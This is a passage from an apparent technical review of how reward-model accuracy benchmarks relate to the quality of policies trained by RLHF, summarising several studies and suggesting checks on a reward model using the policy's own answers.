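It is unclear why a different starting model matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor answers from the model they started from. This bias may affect PPO more than best-of-n, because PPO can move a policy toward answers it rarely gave before, while best-of-n only picks among answers the policy already gives. The evidence that the starting model matters comes from one policy and a handful of reward models.

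### Two earlier warnings

Doubts about accuracy were not new. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different share of labels reversed. Each of the ten served in turn as the true measure of quality, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. They then measured how much of the possible improvement each substitute achieved:

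share of improvement = (gain from training on the substitute) / (gain from training on the true measure).

Both gains are measured in true quality. Accuracy on the first version of RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But substitute reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies.

Wen and colleagues compared this with a simple theory in which a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Accuracy then determines how much of a rise in score is real:

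real share of a rise in score = sin²( 180° × (accuracy − 0.5) ).

The real share is 10% when accuracy is 60%, 50% when it is 75%, and 90% when it is 90%. Under this theory, true quality should always rise with the score. In some of the experiments it fell as the score rose, so the errors can't have been only independent noise.

The most useful test for PPO compared high-ranked answers with middling ones, while the most useful test for best-of-n compared middling answers with poor ones. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that errors among the best answers do the most damage under strong optimization.

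Testing reward models on the policy's own answers did not consistently improve predictions in one study. When Wen and colleagues replaced the test answers with samples from the policy, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. However, their reward models differed only in random label errors. A reward model trained on easy pairs may make systematic errors, which are more likely to show up on some models' answers than on others'.

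In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies with several reward models, put the policies on Chatbot Arena and compared users' votes with each reward model's benchmark results. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse policies.

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, PPE, includes a good test of how well reward models rank answers from a single model. For each of 2,555 prompts with a checkable solution, one model wrote 32 answers. They generally kept only prompts on which 10 to 90% of the answers were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the best reward model picked the correct one 69% of the time. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

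The same Skywork model scores 75.8 on RewardBench 2. In maths, it picks the one correct answer out of four 70.5% of the time on that benchmark, but it gets only 63% of PPE's pairs right, although choosing between two answers should be easier. The questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if the model is better at telling different models' answers apart than at ranking samples from one model.

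### Why some errors matter more than others

A reward model can make many mistakes without harming the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest setting, the push on each answer is

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

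Training pushes up the probability of answers with above-average scores, and it pushes common ones harder than rare ones. The table uses the probabilities and scores from one of their simulations. In the last column, the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer the lowest possible score.

| Answer | True quality | Probability | Push with true scores | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
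| Best | 1 | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad ones | −1 | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With perfectly accurate scores, training pushes the mediocre answer up eight times as strongly as the best one. The best answer becomes less likely at first, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The error removes the competition from the mediocre answer, so the best answer becomes more likely from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by the mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough initially.

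From this analysis they sort errors by their effects:

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, since the policy may move toward the bad answer |
| A bad but common answer gets a middling score | Harmful, since the policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer's wrong score is below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless the answer is among the best |
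| A very rare answer gets a wrong score | Almost harmless |
| A mediocre but common answer gets a low score | Can help the policy find the best answer |

They saw similar behavior in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to meet two constraints, such as starting with a verb, at the same time. When one constraint was much easier, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only complete success avoided this, but in one setting about half of the runs then learned neither constraint.

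The theory covers a single prompt and a very simple policy. It also suggests that mediocre answers may do less harm when they resemble the best one, because raising the probability of one answer also raises the probability of the other. That could apply to frontier pairs, whose answers often share much of their content.

A reward model trained on easy pairs can still guide the policy early in training by giving bad answers below-average scores, even if it can't rank the rest. As the policy improves, bad answers become rare, and more of the training signal comes from differences between good answers, which the reward model may never have learned.

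### One accuracy, opposite results

Shang and colleagues then trained four small policies on UltraFeedback prompts with 13 reward models each, using RLOO, an alternative to PPO that needs less compute. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" scores, and its scores also determined which answers counted as better in both test sets. The table shows the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's "true" improvement, recalculated from the published results.

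| Policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.18 |

For every policy, UltraFeedback accuracy predicted training gains better than RewardBench 2 scores did, but still poorly. With only 13 reward models, most of these correlations could be due to chance. The exception is OLMo, for which the reward models that did best on RewardBench 2 tended to produce the smallest gains.

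Shang and colleagues attribute RewardBench 2's weaker results to the mismatch in prompts. A reward model's mistakes on kinds of prompts the policy never trains on have little effect. The test answers may also contribute, but rare answers are probably not the main problem. RewardBench 2 includes off-topic replies and planted errors that a policy would seldom produce, yet giving less weight to answers the policy was unlikely to write didn't consistently improve predictions.

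A single accuracy figure also could not have predicted all the results, because the same reward model could improve one policy and harm another. A small InternLM reward model got 82.8% of the UltraFeedback pairs right. It improved OLMo more than any of the other 12 reward models did (0.28), but it made the 1B Llama and the Qwen policy much worse than before training (−1.95 and −0.97).

These experiments also suggest that using a reward model from the same family as the policy doesn't always help. The four Qwen3-based reward models improved the Qwen policy by between 2.20 and 2.21, about as much as a Mistral-based one did. This doesn't refute Malik and colleagues' result, since the two studies used different algorithms, policies and data.

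Shang and colleagues propose a "harm-aware" version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answers all score below the policy's average, since training would make those answers less likely anyway. This version usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Newer results on reward models and close answers

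Other studies from 2026 had similar results. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models that served as judges during training and had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and PPE. A Qwen3-8B policy's test results kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B, even though its reward rose steadily in both runs.

In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the best reward model picked the right answer out of four only about 49% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the stronger models on RMGAP, scores 78.4 on RewardBench 2. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports that its scores predict best-of-n and PPO results better than those of other benchmarks.

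*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives two possible reasons why judges with the same error rate can train different policies, but doesn't measure how much each contributes. First, a wrong label changes the DPO update by an amount that depends on the pair, so it matters which pairs a judge mislabels. Second, the judge affects which pairs remain in the data. In the paper's training setup, the judge evaluated each pair in both orders, and pairs on which its verdicts canceled out were dropped. Close pairs seem the most likely to be dropped, in which case the policy would learn nothing from them.

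### Checking a reward model on the current policy's answers

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) separates two reasons why a judge may stop being useful: the policy's answers may no longer differ in quality, or the judge may be unable to rank them. If two answers differ in quality by Δ and the judge picks the better one with probability q, choosing by its verdict instead of at random gains on average

gain = (q − 0.5) × Δ.

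The gain is 0.8 when the difference is 2 and q is 90%, but only 0.05 when the difference is 0.5 and q is 60%. A developer can't tell from a falling gain which of the two has changed, so they need to measure both.

The most direct check is to draw pairs of answers from the current policy on its training prompts, have trusted raters label them and see how often the reward model agrees. Raters disagree on close pairs, so even a perfect reward model would fall well short of 100%. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the number of labels needed to tell a perfect reward model from one that guesses, with a 5% risk of error either way, is roughly:

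| Gap between the answers | Agreement of a perfect reward model | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 175 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1,080 |

One label per pair is enough, because the noise averages out over many pairs. Broukhim and colleagues paid 26 cents per judgment. At that rate, 1,080 labels would cost about $280, roughly four times the cost of determining the order of a single pair with a gap of 0.2. Detecting a partly skilled reward model would take more labels. If the developer plans to use PPO, Wen and colleagues' results suggest including pairs of high-ranked and middling answers.

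A developer could also plot a best-of-n curve, as in PPE, by having the reward model pick from 1, 2, 4 and up to 32 of the policy's answers and measuring the true quality of its picks. With a reward model that can only tell good answers from bad ones, quality should rise at first, as the model avoids the bad answers, and then level off, whereas with a perfect one it would keep rising. If quality falls as n grows, the reward model is rewarding some flaw in the policy's answers. Frick and colleagues saw this over-optimization with many reward models on a coding test.

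Scores for equally good answers are worth checking too. *The Flip Side of RLHF* proposes comparing each score with a reference value for the prompt, to avoid reinforcing false differences between such answers. In its example, two equivalent answers about color cinematography scored 7.7 and 7.5, well above the reference of 5.4, so the method treats both as good and doesn't train the reward model to separate them.

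Checking the reward model before training isn't enough, because the policy's answers change during training. The experiments in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used an answer key to check the reward on all 25,600 answers in a run. The reward ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 95.6% of the time. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so a developer would have to periodically label a small sample of new answers, and stop training or retrain the reward model when agreement on close pairs drops toward 50%.
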